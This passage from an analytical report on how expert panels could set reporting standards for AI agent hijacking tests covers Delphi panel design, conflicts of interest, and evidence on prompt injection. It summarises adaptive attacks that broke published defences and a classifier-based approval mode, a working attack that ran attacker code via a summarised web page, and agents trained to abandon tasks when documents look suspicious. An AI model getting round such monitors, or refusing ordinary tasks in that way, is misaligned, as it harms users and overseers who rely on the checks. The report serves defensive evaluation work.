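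ALTER (2026), an Israeli organisation that lent Manheim to the project, wrote in its mid-year update that the Delphi was complete and the results paper was being written. Readers will need each group's ratings of each item to tell which results depended on the rule. Individuals and organisations around the world have signed a public statement that accompanied the project's first guidance, and *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* took the signatures as a sign of support across sectors. The signatures suggest that many people find the guidance acceptable, but someone can sign a general statement without agreeing to report any particular figure.

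A panel on hijacking might approve every general practice and still disagree about the details. For example, its members could all want developers to describe the attacker but differ on whether that means the attacker's budget, its access to the model or the number of attempts.

### Dropouts

Panels lose members between rounds, and those who leave may hold different opinions from those who stay. Members who learn from the feedback that they are in a minority may be especially likely to drop out. The remaining members will then appear to agree more than the original panel did.

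If two of the 16 opponents in the invented vote skipped the second round and everyone else repeated their ratings, support would rise to 75.5% (74 of 98 members) and opposition would fall to 14.3% (14 of 98). The item would now pass both the usual rule and the 75% rule. The panel would have kept 98% of its members and 93% of its developer staff, well above the roughly 80% per group that Williamson and colleagues consider satisfactory in most situations.

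Real panels often lose more people than that. In a project on surgery for oesophageal cancer, 15% of the professionals and 17% of the patients dropped out between the first two rounds. COS-STAD kept 233 of its 253 participants overall, but losses ranged from 2% among people who develop core outcome sets to 21% among those who write clinical guidelines.

Organisers can look for bias by comparing the first-round ratings of members who left with those of members who stayed. Until 2017, only one core outcome project had examined this. It compared each participant's average rating across all outcomes, which can miss bias on a single outcome. For example, developer staff who left might have rated "safeguards off" low and everything else high, and their average would look normal. Comparing ratings for each outcome would be more informative, particularly for outcomes that pass by a few votes.

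Far more people can be missing before the first round starts. The COS-STAD team invited 857 investigators of clinical trials, but only 46 people took part in that category. The team had almost no way to learn what the others thought, and a retention rate calculated from those who joined leaves them out.

### Whose ratings members see

The organisers of a panel with several groups can show members everyone's ratings combined, only those of their own group, or those of each group separately. Brookes and colleagues tested the last two options in randomised trials within real Delphi surveys, and Williamson and colleagues summarise those trials. The type of feedback affected how participants rated items in the next round and which items remained at the end. The two groups' ratings moved closer together when participants saw ratings from both groups.

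The invented panel shows why this might happen. If developer staff saw only their own group's ratings, they would learn that just over half of their colleagues had rated the item 1 to 3, so the opponents would have little reason to reconsider. If they saw each group's ratings separately, they would also learn that 62 of the 70 other members considered the item critical. Two opponents might well then move from 3 to 4, which would be enough for the item to pass the usual rule.

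It is hard to say whether that would be an improvement, because the two might have realised that buyers needed the figure, or they might just have got tired of being outnumbered. Some projects ask members to explain any large change in their ratings, which helps to distinguish persuasion from pressure. Showing each group's ratings separately still seems the better choice for a hijacking panel, because members can't consider a disagreement they don't know about.

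Smaller decisions, such as the order of the questions, can also matter. In the project on oesophageal cancer, the researchers randomly varied whether the questionnaire began with clinical or patient-reported outcomes. The order appeared to affect how many people responded and how they rated the outcomes. The easiest precaution is to give different members the items in different orders.

The organisers also decide whether members can reconsider every item. In the *Guidance List for repOrting Bibliometric AnaLyses*, items that reached 80% in the first round were final, so members couldn't change their ratings after seeing the feedback. The oesophageal cancer project started with 67 outcomes and used a more lenient rule in the first round than in the second. It kept an outcome after the first round if, in at least one group, half the members rated it 7 to 9 and no more than 15% rated it 1 to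 3. Other groups could then come to support an outcome that only one group had valued at first.

### Agreement and validity

Even a perfectly run panel can agree on a list that omits an important outcome. Professionals developed the early core sets in rheumatology without patients. When OMERACT held a workshop on patients' perspectives in 2002, ten years after its first conference, fatigue emerged as a major outcome in rheumatoid arthritis. The professionals' earlier agreement had not revealed this omission.

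A hijacking panel could make a similar mistake by approving what developers already measure. The success rate on a single attempt is easy to measure and understand, so it might get nearly unanimous support, even though Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6 showed that it can be a poor guide to how often a persistent attacker succeeds.

High final agreement can also result partly from the rules for dropping items. The panel for *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) started with 60 experts and ran for six rounds. In the last two rounds, the organisers kept only best practices with more than 80% agreement, and final agreement on the list was above 90% for each problem it addressed. Some of that agreement may reflect persuasion, but removing unpopular items would raise the figure even if nobody had changed their mind.

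Supporters of the Delphi can reply that it is meant for questions that data can't settle. Khan and Prithula (2025), who propose panels of synthetic experts in *PSI-DELPHI*, argue that structured expert judgment is unavoidable where there is no empirical data or objective ground truth. Whether buyers should know how a model performs without safeguards is largely a question of this kind, because the answer depends on what buyers need and what they are entitled to know.

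The reply is convincing for that item but not for every item. Testers can measure whether ten attempts reveal weaknesses that one attempt misses, and how often an automated judge miscounts successes. A panel that votes on such questions is guessing at answers it could get from tests. Medicine separates the choice of outcomes from the choice of instruments, and the panel could reasonably do the same by deciding what readers need to know and leaving testers to find out which measurements provide it. An item that passed the vote would still have to meet the conditions that Chouldechova and colleagues set for comparing two success rates.

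ALTER expects the Evals-Consensus results to be useful for showing more clearly where experts agree and disagree, "not as a final answer" on what evaluations should look like. Kirkham and colleagues are similarly careful about core outcome sets. In their view, a good set is one that researchers use and that improves outcomes for patients, and nobody can judge this from how the set was developed.

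## Who should sit on the panel

The rheumatologists who agreed on the first core set for rheumatoid arthritis knew the disease well, but they left out one of its major effects, which patients later raised. A hijacking panel made up of developers and testers could miss something equally important, so its organisers need to consider who would notice such an omission.

### How fatigue got onto the list

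At OMERACT's first conference in 1992, participants agreed on seven outcomes to measure in drug trials for rheumatoid arthritis: tender joints, swollen joints, pain, physical function, a blood test for inflammation, and overall ratings by the doctor and the patient. Three of these come from patients' own reports, but professionals had chosen what to ask them about.

After patients raised fatigue at the 2002 workshop, researchers examined whether existing questionnaires measured it well. In 2006, 14 years after the original list, OMERACT agreed that trials should measure fatigue alongside the core set whenever possible.

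The patients contributed most by raising fatigue, which wasn't on the list. If the organisers had only asked them to rate the seven existing outcomes, fatigue might have been left out. Who helps to draft the long list therefore matters at least as much as who votes on it.

The COS-STAD standards cover patients' views on the initial list of outcomes as well as their later involvement. Kirkham and colleagues define the patient group as people who have experienced the condition or are affected by it, including family members and carers. They also count industry among the researchers who will use a set and should help develop it.

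Citing a review of published sets, Kirkham and colleagues wrote in 2017 that patient involvement needed improvement and that few existing sets would meet all 11 standards. In their own project, patient representatives made up only about 5% of the final round, and the management group that settled the unresolved items had none. The team acknowledged the low patient involvement and planned to ask patient organisations for feedback afterwards.

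### Who holds the patient's place

Users whose mailboxes the agent reads are obvious candidates because they can say what they would want to know and which losses matter. For example, they can say that a leaked medical letter is far worse than a leaked calendar, or that a deleted appointment is a nuisance while a payment to a stranger may be gone for good. But they often can't tell the panel what has happened to them. People with arthritis know when they are tired, whereas a user may never learn that an agent was hijacked, especially if it reports only that it finished the ordinary task.

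Organisations that deploy agents choose the agents' tools and permissions, keep their logs and deal with the consequences when something goes wrong. They also need better figures. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies using other firms' AI rarely have the developer information they need to test it in their own setting. It argues that a test result should apply only to a defined use, since the same model might draft emails in one office and screen job applicants in another. Deployers on a panel would probably press for separate results for each surface and set of tools.

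A deploying organisation is more like a hospital than a patient. An employer might prefer an assistant that rarely interrupts staff to ask for confirmation, even if that makes their mail easier to steal, and might prefer not to publicise an incident. The panel needs deployers, but they can't speak for the people whose data they hold.

Third parties are the easiest to forget. Someone who writes to a clinic may not know that an agent reads the clinic's mail, and a hijacked agent could forward that letter or send a fraudulent message to everyone in the address book. The victims never chose the agent and may not be customers of the developer or the clinic. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that affect people most. An attack success rate does little to prevent this,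 because it can count a leaked calendar the same as a fraudulent message sent to 500 people.

The closest equivalent to the patient is a group of affected people that includes both users and third parties. Deployers would form a separate group. Consumer and privacy organisations could represent third parties, who are hard to recruit directly. The organisers could also interview people who have lost data or money through a hijacked agent before drafting the long list.

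Some items would be too technical for affected people, such as the choice between per-attempt and per-scenario rates. An "unable to score" option helps, but it can leave very few votes. If 10 of 15 affected people chose it, the other five would decide for the group, and under a rule requiring 70% support in every group, two of them could block the item. It would be better to ask affected people what they need to know and let people who run tests choose the rate.

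### What the other groups know and want

Five other groups have a good claim to seats. Each has useful knowledge and some reason to prefer an easy or a demanding list:

| Group | What it knows | Possible gain from an easy list | Possible gain from a hard list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | What tests cost and which results exist | Less work and better-looking figures | An advantage over rivals whose models resist less well |
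| Security testers | How attackers work and which defences fail | Good relations with the developers who hire them | More demand for testing |
| Government institutes | How several developers' models compare | Easier cooperation with developers | Better evidence for advising ministers |
| Regulators | What they can check and enforce | Fewer disputes with companies | Firmer grounds for acting against a company |
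| Insurers | What incidents cost | More customers who qualify for cover | A sounder basis for setting prices |

Developers' incentives could become stronger if lawmakers adopt the list. Kalkar and colleagues describe several new American state laws on outside assessment. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to undergo annual independent audits for catastrophic risk. California has created an official designation for verification organisations but does not require anyone to use them. Many of these measures note the lack of agreed standards and rely on existing guidance. A voluntary hijacking list might be the only guidance available on its subject, so the items a developer votes on now may later become legal duties.

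Testers may not be free to share much of what they know. The non-profit METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, although METR could publish its main conclusions and say that redactions had occurred. A tester under similar restrictions on a Delphi panel could rate an item 9 but be unable to explain why, which would make the rating less useful to the other members.

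The pool of specialists is also small. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that organisations employ only a few hundred people to test advanced models for safety. Some of them belong to more than one of the groups in the table. Rajiv Dattani, for example, co-founded an AI insurance company, sits on METR's board and was a founding adviser to Transluce, which also tests AI models. He could join a hijacking panel as either an insurer or a tester, and the organisers' choice would affect the balance of the groups.

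### Group differences in the Evals-Consensus Delphi

The Evals-Consensus Delphi on AI testing gives some evidence of how these groups vote. Developers favoured piloting a test before the main run, but not pre-run checks that outsiders could verify. Government institutes and regulators wanted both, and auditors favoured neither.

Self-interest could explain the developers' position, since they would stay in control of a pilot but not of an external check. It explains the auditors' position less well, because external checks would create work for them. Time pressure may be one reason, as Kalkar and colleagues report that developers have demanded extremely fast turnarounds from outside evaluators, who may not want another compulsory step before they can start. Whatever the reason, organisers can't assume that auditors will vote for whatever makes a test stricter.

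These differences also show how much a panel's results depend on who sits on it. Without the auditors, all the remaining groups would have favoured piloting. Without the institutes and regulators, neither remaining group would have favoured external checks, and a reader could have concluded that experts saw little need for them.

Anthropic's staff declined to take part, citing lack of time. That is believable, given how long a Delphi takes, but their absence matters more for a hijacking list than for most subjects. Anthropic has published more detailed hijacking results than its rivals, so its staff know how much work it takes to test several surfaces with safeguards on and off.

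A company's absence can also distort what developers as a group appear to think. In the invented vote on reporting results with safeguards off, 12 of 30 developer staff supported the item. Suppose eight of those 12 worked for a company that already published such results, and that company declined to join. Support among developers would fall from 40% to 18% (4 of 22), and the industry would appear to oppose the item overwhelmingly.

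The organisers shouldn't wait for every large developer to join, because a single company that was too busy to take part could then stop the project. They could offer a shorter questionnaire, invite several people from each company, and ask companies that decline for written comments on the draft. They should also name the companies that declined, so that readers don't assume all the major developers agreed.

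### Conflicts of interest

The main existing rules on independence in AI testing are in AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations of AI systems that the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025. The forum is a network of outside testing organisations that Transluce founded and chairs. Its eight founding members are all in the United States or the United Kingdom. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of the standard.

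According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), AEF-1 covers whether evaluators had enough access, time and computing power, and whether they controlled their methods and how their results were presented. Its main provisions on conflicts of interest bar the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator organisationally or financially, and require the evaluator to publish and follow a conflicts policy and to disclose any potential conflict relevant to the evaluation.

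The forum went further in September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies called for outside evaluators to work inside their firms. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter that sets five conditions:

- Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose and reduce conflicts of interest. AI companies may not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on their findings.
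- Companies bring in several organisations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access, with only limited and temporary redactions.
- Companies may not retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators' funding should be secure enough to survive them.
- Evaluators get the same access as the company's own senior risk staff, apart from customers' sensitive data.

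In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman doubts that the forum's members are independent. He traces money from investors in AI companies to charities, and from those charities to evaluators, with staff moving between all three. He asks how people would react if oil companies and their charities had the same ties to the groups that assessed them. He argues that public trust depends on how such ties look to a reasonable outsider, but he doesn't identify a finding that the ties changed.

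People involved in the forum's work responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1, which he also criticised in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), published on 3 December. One item on the AEF-1 checklist is whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the company or a direct competitor, which misses people who have just left the company or hope to join it. According to Bak-Coleman, one evaluator in METR's assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, and the checklist answer was still "No". His source is METR's own disclosures, so METR hadn't hidden the talks.

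He also objects that AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's stake in them but doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and OpenAI named the company as one of its embedded assessors in November 2026. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that it isn't clear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Other objections concern relatives and friends, donors' stakes in AI companies, and evaluators' hopes of being invited back.

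AEF-1's general duty to disclose relevant conflicts could cover many of these cases, but it lets evaluators decide what is relevant. Some scientific journals are more specific. *PNAS*, for instance, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. The forum could close the gap in disclosure about employment by setting a similar period and asking about job offers.

Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, last updated a month before the criticism, is an example of more detailed disclosure. Transluce bars staff from evaluating a developer if they work for that developer, or if they or their spouse have a significant financial interest in it. It also reports that unrestricted donations from employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, two companies it might evaluate, made up 32% and 6% of its 2025 revenue, respectively. These figures count only donors who worked for a developer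 when they gave, so they could leave out donations from former employees with large shareholdings.

A hijacking panel raises a somewhat different problem, because its members set a rule for every company rather than judging one. Anonymous voting gives them some protection, since a developer can't easily punish a tester for a rating it can't trace. But anonymity hides conflicts of interest from readers, so the organisers would have to collect declarations of interest and publish a summary for each group.

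Bak-Coleman cites a rule from American heart specialists that could help. Their guideline panel members with ties to a competing product may join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations it affects. Applied strictly to a hijacking list, the rule would take away developers' votes on almost every item. In the invented vote, support for reporting results with safeguards off would rise from 74% to 89%, and the count would no longer show any opposition. The result would be cleaner but less informative, so developers should probably keep their votes in a separate group, and the organisers should publish each result with and without members who have declared ties to a developer.

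### How to weigh the groups

COS-STAD does not specify how much weight each group should get. Two of its candidate standards would have required developers of core sets to say how they took account of different groups' views, but the management group left them out because it thought the more general standards could cover them. The organisers of a hijacking panel would have to choose the weighting themselves, and the main options favour different people.

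Pooled voting counts every member equally, so it favours whichever group recruits the most people. Developers have far more staff than auditors or privacy organisations, and an open invitation would let one company enrol dozens of its employees. If 20 more developer staff who opposed the item joined the invented panel of 100, pooled support would drop from 74% to 62%. A limit on members per company would prevent this.

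Giving each group equal weight makes recruitment less important. With the same 20 newcomers, the average of the four groups' support would fall only from 76% to 72%. Members of the smallest groups gain the most influence. In that panel, each auditor's vote would count for more than two and a half times as much as each academic's, because there are 15 auditors and 40 academics. But organisers can change the result by redrawing the groups. If a panel had three groups, for developers, auditors and government bodies, splitting the last into institutes and regulators would raise the government side's share of the vote from a third to a half. In the Evals-Consensus results, this split would raise support for external checks from one group in three to two in four.

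Giving each group a veto protects minorities, but it also favours anyone content with the present situation. Under a rule requiring 70% support in every group, five of the 15 auditors, ten of the 30 developer staff or 13 of the 40 academics could block an item. The auditors alone would block both practices in the Evals-Consensus example. Developers would gain most, since they can go on publishing whatever they like until the panel agrees on something. Affected people would gain little, because a veto can only keep items off the list and their usual difficulty is getting them on. Fatigue, for example, would still have needed the rheumatologists' approval.

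Equal weight is the best of the three options for a hijacking list, provided that the organisers fix the groups before they recruit anyone. They could add one exception for affected people. Any item that at least 70% of that group considered critical would go to the final meeting, even if the overall vote went against it. The other groups could still reject it there, but would have to give reasons.

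A group can have a large share of the votes and still have little influence over the questions being voted on. Adan and colleagues distinguish between contributing material to an evaluation and setting its rules, such as what counts as harm and how to score it. In a 2025 international test of AI agents, Kenya's AI safety institute built tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise and its main testing and analysis, and there is no record of Kenya running any of the models.

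In a Delphi process, the steering group has most of the control over the outcome set, because it words the items, merges similar ones and often decides what the vote leaves unresolved. If it merges "the agent tells its user what happened" into a general item on transparency, the panel can't vote on that outcome separately. Affected people and deployers should therefore have seats on the steering group from the start, and no developer or testing company should have a majority.

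## Where the medical comparison fails when attackers adapt

Even a well-balanced panel would be borrowing a method that medicine developed for diseases. Attackers, unlike diseases, read security reports and change their attacks in response. This weakens the comparison with medicine in several ways, though some matter less than they first appear to. Biometrics and security certification, which also test against attackers, have found partial answers.

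### An opponent that responds to the test

A defence against hijacking can fail because an attacker has studied how it works. By contrast, publishing a trial that shows a drug lowers blood pressure doesn't make the drug less effective. Antibiotics are a partial exception because bacteria evolve resistance, but they do so in response to the drug, not to published research about it.

In CAISI's tests, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known attacks much better than the previous version, so a fixed test would have shown clear progress. Red-teamers then wrote new attacks that raised the success rate from 11% to 81%. They developed these attacks on some of the tasks in AgentDojo's simulated office and tested them on the others. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, which they were not designed for. Repeating attacks had a smaller effect on the success rate.

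The broadest evidence comes from Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, adapting their attacks to each one. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, and the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The results for prompt injection include these:

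| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Make the user's request stand out from other text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text for attacks | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text for attacks | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

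The success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks had been as low as 1% against the defences in the first row and 2% against MetaSecAlign. In a contest with more than 500 participants, people broke every defence they attacked. Collectively, they succeeded in all of a selected set of scenarios, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of them.

These are close to worst-case results. Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to beat each defence, assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and gave the attack program access to the screening tools' confidence scores. They caution that the rates aren't necessarily comparable between defences, since they followed each original paper's test. But the results show that a near-zero rate against known attacks is poor evidence of resistance to new ones.

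PromptGuard is the classifier in Meta's LlamaFirewall. Nasr and colleagues attacked it without the auditing program that works alongside it, so they didn't refute Meta's 1.75% figure. But a buyer should read that figure only as a measure of resistance to AgentDojo's stock attacks.

Supporters of a minimum list can reply that "resistance to attacks developed for this agent" could stay on the list while testers replaced the attacks, but this works only if everyone agrees on what counts as an adaptive attacker. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that machine-learning researchers use "adaptive" for an attacker who knows how the defence works, while security researchers use it for one who refines an attack by repeatedly trying it on the target. The distinction affects how resistant a system appears. In both tests of MELON, the attack program refined its attempts, but knowledge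 of the design raised its success rate by 19 percentage points.

### What a zero shows

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an auto mode in which a classifier approves or blocks the agent's actions, so that the user doesn't have to approve each one. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The testers ran 72 prompt injection scenarios, which Anthropic had not seen, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex with a similar review mode, was hijacked in 42 of 720 attempts (5.83%).

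As with the zeros in the browser tests, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, a limit that comes from a short calculation. Suppose that each scenario has the same chance *p* of ending in a hijack, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no hijacks in *n* scenarios is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance exactly 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

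The approximation, known as the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For 72 scenarios, the exact limit is 4.1% and the rule gives 4.2%, so a result of zero hijacks is compatible with hijacks in up to about one scenario in 25. Using all 720 attempts would lower the limit to 0.4%, but runs of the same scenario are unlikely to be independent.

Even that limit applies only to attacks like the ones in the sample. Trajectory Labs had optimised its attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, which it left out of the results. This was a sensible way to give every tested model new attacks, but it also means that nobody adapted an attack to Opus 5 or to auto mode. A real attacker's next attack is not a random draw from the same pool as those 72 scenarios, so the limit would not cover it however large the sample was.

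The zero also can't show how much auto mode adds, because the attacks rarely succeeded without it. With auto mode off and no other safeguards, the same attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts. The same test was much more informative about OpenAI's safeguard, since attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with the review mode.

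Anthropic also published other, nonzero results for auto mode in the same article. Its classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands in a study that compared it with 1,053 paid testers, who missed 86%. After improvements, it also missed 7% of the synthetic attacks that the safety company Apollo Research had inserted into records of coding sessions. These tests measured different things, so none of the figures is wrong, but the zero was the one people repeated. Willison quotes a remark that the article should have been called "defeating the lethal trifecta". The "lethal trifecta" is his name for the risky combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out.

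On 26 August 2026, 19 days after Anthropic's article, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published a working attack on Opus 5 in auto mode. According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, a request to summarise a web page could end with the attacker's code running on the user's computer. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that the main version of the attack worked in three of five runs. Another version worked in three of five runs in one configuration and four of five in a second.

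These are the "60% to 80%" that news reports quoted, and the samples are tiny. Three successes in five runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Rehberger called the results representative of a motivated attack "but not comprehensive". The runs establish that an attack exists and works often, which is enough to show that the zero didn't cover every attack.

As Crosley notes, both results can be true, because Rehberger's attack was not among the 72 scenarios. It might also belong to a different category. Willison (2026) accepted a reader's point that the agent never followed instructions from the website, so the attack wasn't a classic prompt injection. He called it a "confused environment attack", in which the attacker arranges the agent's surroundings so that a reasonable action has a harmful result.

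If hijacking means a successful prompt injection, an outcome set for hijacking would leave out an attack that runs a stranger's program on the user's computer by other means. A panel would have to decide whether to define the outcome by how the attack works or by the harm it does. Defining it by harm would serve buyers better, because otherwise a developer could report zero hijacks while attackers got what they wanted by another route.

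Anthropic told Rehberger that auto mode was working as designed. In his paraphrase, Anthropic regards auto mode as a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, "not a security guarantee". That is a reasonable description of any classifier, and it should have appeared next to the 0.00% figure.

### When the measure becomes the target

Unlike a drug company, which can't train a drug to do well in a trial, an AI developer can train a model on the attacks in a test. A good score may then mean little, as the jump in MetaSecAlign's attack success rate from 2% to 96% shows. Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-zero rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

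After the 2026 competition, Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on models that anyone can download. This helps developers fix weaknesses, but a later score on the benchmark built from the competition may partly reflect training on those attacks.

The attack programs have targets too. He and colleagues studied two of them, PISmith and RL-Hammer, which learn to write injections by getting a reward for each success. Both attacked the same small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. The researchers then trained a copy of the model on each program's successful attacks and tested both copies against three kinds of attack that neither had seen. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, gives the counts behind the percentages:

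| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate against the original model | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Successful attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Tasks hijacked after training, under the most successful new attack | 19 of 40 (47.5%) | 11 of 40 (27.5%) |

The program that found more attacks produced the weaker agent. He and colleagues think this is partly because both programs kept finding the same few strategies. The programs' checks for variety measured differences in wording, so a rephrased attack could pass as a new one. The gap of eight tasks could be partly luck, and the researchers had picked those 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on them. But the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups they tried.

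A developer's statement that it trained against thousands of successful attacks is therefore hard to interpret, as is any count of attacks found. Dziemian and colleagues treated two attacks on the same model and scenario as duplicates only if they matched character for character. Their 8,648 successful attacks could therefore include many versions of one idea, and they did find strategies that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios.

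Counting distinct techniques would be better, but researchers haven't agreed on how to tell them apart. *AutoPI* (2026) reports the diversity of its attacks as a separate result, and notes that the categories in two earlier lists of techniques overlap. *SoK* (2026) attempts a single classification. When it re-sorted an earlier list of 35 techniques, some fit into either of two families, and it dropped others because they were ways of searching for attacks rather than types of attack. Until researchers agree on one scheme, two developers could group the same successful attacks differently and report different numbers of weaknesses.

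A single target can also make an agent less useful. He et al. warn that an agent rewarded only for the final result can learn to abandon the task whenever a document looks suspicious. Their method, PIPETTE, aims to avoid this by training the agent to keep the parts of its reasoning that serve the user. After this training, Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, up from 61.86%. Stock attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average, but attackers who kept rewriting their injections over about 250 tries hijacked up to 10% of the 40 weak tasks on the three models tested.

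The best protection against training to the test is to keep some of the test secret. Apollo Research gave Anthropic one set of successful attacks on auto mode, waited for the company to improve its classifier, and then retested with a separate set that Anthropic never saw. Auto mode caught about half the attacks in the second set that it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. This is good evidence that the improvement went beyond the attacks Apollo had shared. A minimum list could use the same separation, because it would publish which outcomes to report and leave the attacks with the testers.

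### One name, several versions

A ten-year-old drug trial still applies to the tablets on sale because the drug's formula is fixed, but the software behind a name like "auto mode" can change within weeks. Trajectory Labs tested the versions of Claude Code and Codex that were current on 17 July. By the time Anthropic published the results three weeks later, OpenAI had released a new version of its review mode, so the 5.83% figure was already out of date. A footnote in Anthropic's article acknowledges that the new version could change the results.

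Claude Code kept changing too. According to Crosley, a release on 1 September stopped automatically approving three categories of action unless the user's set-up marks them as expected. A release the next day added a stricter setting for machines that run unattended. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps, although its published data covered only Claude Code. Someone comparing the July result of zero with Rehberger's August result, or either with a test run in November, would be comparing different systems that share a name.

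Developers could address this by reporting the exact version and date, as Anthropic did, and saying which changes would require a new test. The last part of Claude Code's version number rose from 205 to 257 in under seven weeks, too fast for any team of human red-teamers to test every release. Developers could rerun an automated test on each release and save human testing for major changes. The automated results would show whether something had got worse, but the human results would be better evidence of resistance to new attacks, so readers would need to know which kind they were looking at.

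### Results that help attackers

Reporting that a drug fails against an infection doesn't make the infection harder to treat, but a full report on a hijacking test could help attackers by including the text of attacks that still work. Developers therefore have a legitimate reason to withhold some details.

AI developers have already discussed this problem for tests of whether models could help someone create a biological weapon. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts information into three levels of disclosure. Dziemian and colleagues released their hijacking data in a similar way, though without following that scheme:

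| Audience | Biological tests | 2026 hijacking competition |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Research question, outline of the methods, main findings, limitations | Success rates by model, the test environment, and 95 attacks on Qwen that worked on no closed model |
| Trusted experts | Full threat models, detailed methods and analysis | All attack data, for the UK and US government institutes |
| Those responsible for the model | Specific vulnerabilities, training data, private datasets | Attacks on each developer's models, for that developer |

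The competition shows that organisers can publish a success rate for every named model without releasing the dangerous attacks. Attackers might use the rates to choose which product to try first, but they can learn that with little effort by experimenting. Nasr and colleagues went further and published their attack methods, arguing that secrecy would be more dangerous because people would keep relying on weak defences.

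Under the Frontier Model Forum's scheme, the level of disclosure can depend on the result, so developers may withhold a model's name or the main findings if a test reveals a serious weakness. This makes sense when the finding could help someone start an epidemic. It would be a mistake for hijacking, because it would let developers report selectively, publishing good results and classifying bad ones as too sensitive. A fixed delay would be safer. The forum suggests that specific vulnerabilities could be shared more widely after a repair or after a set period, such as 12 months. For hijacking, developers could publish the attack success rate immediately and the attack text later.

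The forum also reports that some experts want more transparency when a developer claims that a model can't do something, because outsiders need to check that the tests were good enough to find the ability. The same reasoning applies to a claim of zero hijacks. A developer that reports zero needs to show that its attackers were competent, which a rate of 20% would at least have shown by itself.

### A few rivals in place of thousands of trials

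Medical reviewers often have many trials of the same treatment, but the 2026 competition covered models from only nine developers. Errors in one company's test won't cancel out errors in another's, so the statistical case for the comparison with medicine is much weaker here.

Competing companies can also use these figures to promote their products. Anthropic's article put its own result of zero next to OpenAI's 5.83%. The test had safeguards against bias: an outside company ran it, Anthropic hadn't seen the scenarios, and both agents used the same browser software. But the testers replaced each company's browser extension, so the test excluded any protections built into it. Anthropic also commissioned the study and decided how to present it. In medicine, a second team could run its own trial of the same drug and publish it within a few years, but an AI agent may no longer be available by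 the time another team tries to test it.

Nine developers can reach agreement much more easily than thousands of trial teams can. But with so few developers, it is more important that an outsider repeats some of the tests, because there won't be many later studies to correct a bad one.

### How biometric testers report attacks

People have long tried to fool fingerprint and face scanners with fakes. The testing standard for these scanners, ISO/IEC's *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), starts from difficulties much like those of hijacking tests. Attackers can make fake fingerprints from so many materials that no tester could assemble a representative set. Error rates for one set of fakes may not apply to another, and a small change to the scanner's hardware or software can make earlier measurements useless.

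ISO/IEC responds by rating each type of fake separately. Fakes made by the same method belong to one type, which the standard calls a species. The main error rate is the share of attacks of one type that the scanner accepts as genuine. A second measure is the highest of these error rates among all the types that an attacker with a given level of ability could produce.

The standard includes an example that shows what an average can hide. Testers try ten types of fake on two systems:

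| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks detected overall | 90% | 85% |
| Detection by type | All attacks of nine types, none of the tenth | 85% of each type |
| Error rate for the most successful type | 100% | 15% |

System 1 has the better average, but an attacker who finds the tenth type can get in every time. ISO/IEC therefore considers System 2 more secure unless something else prevents attackers from using that type.

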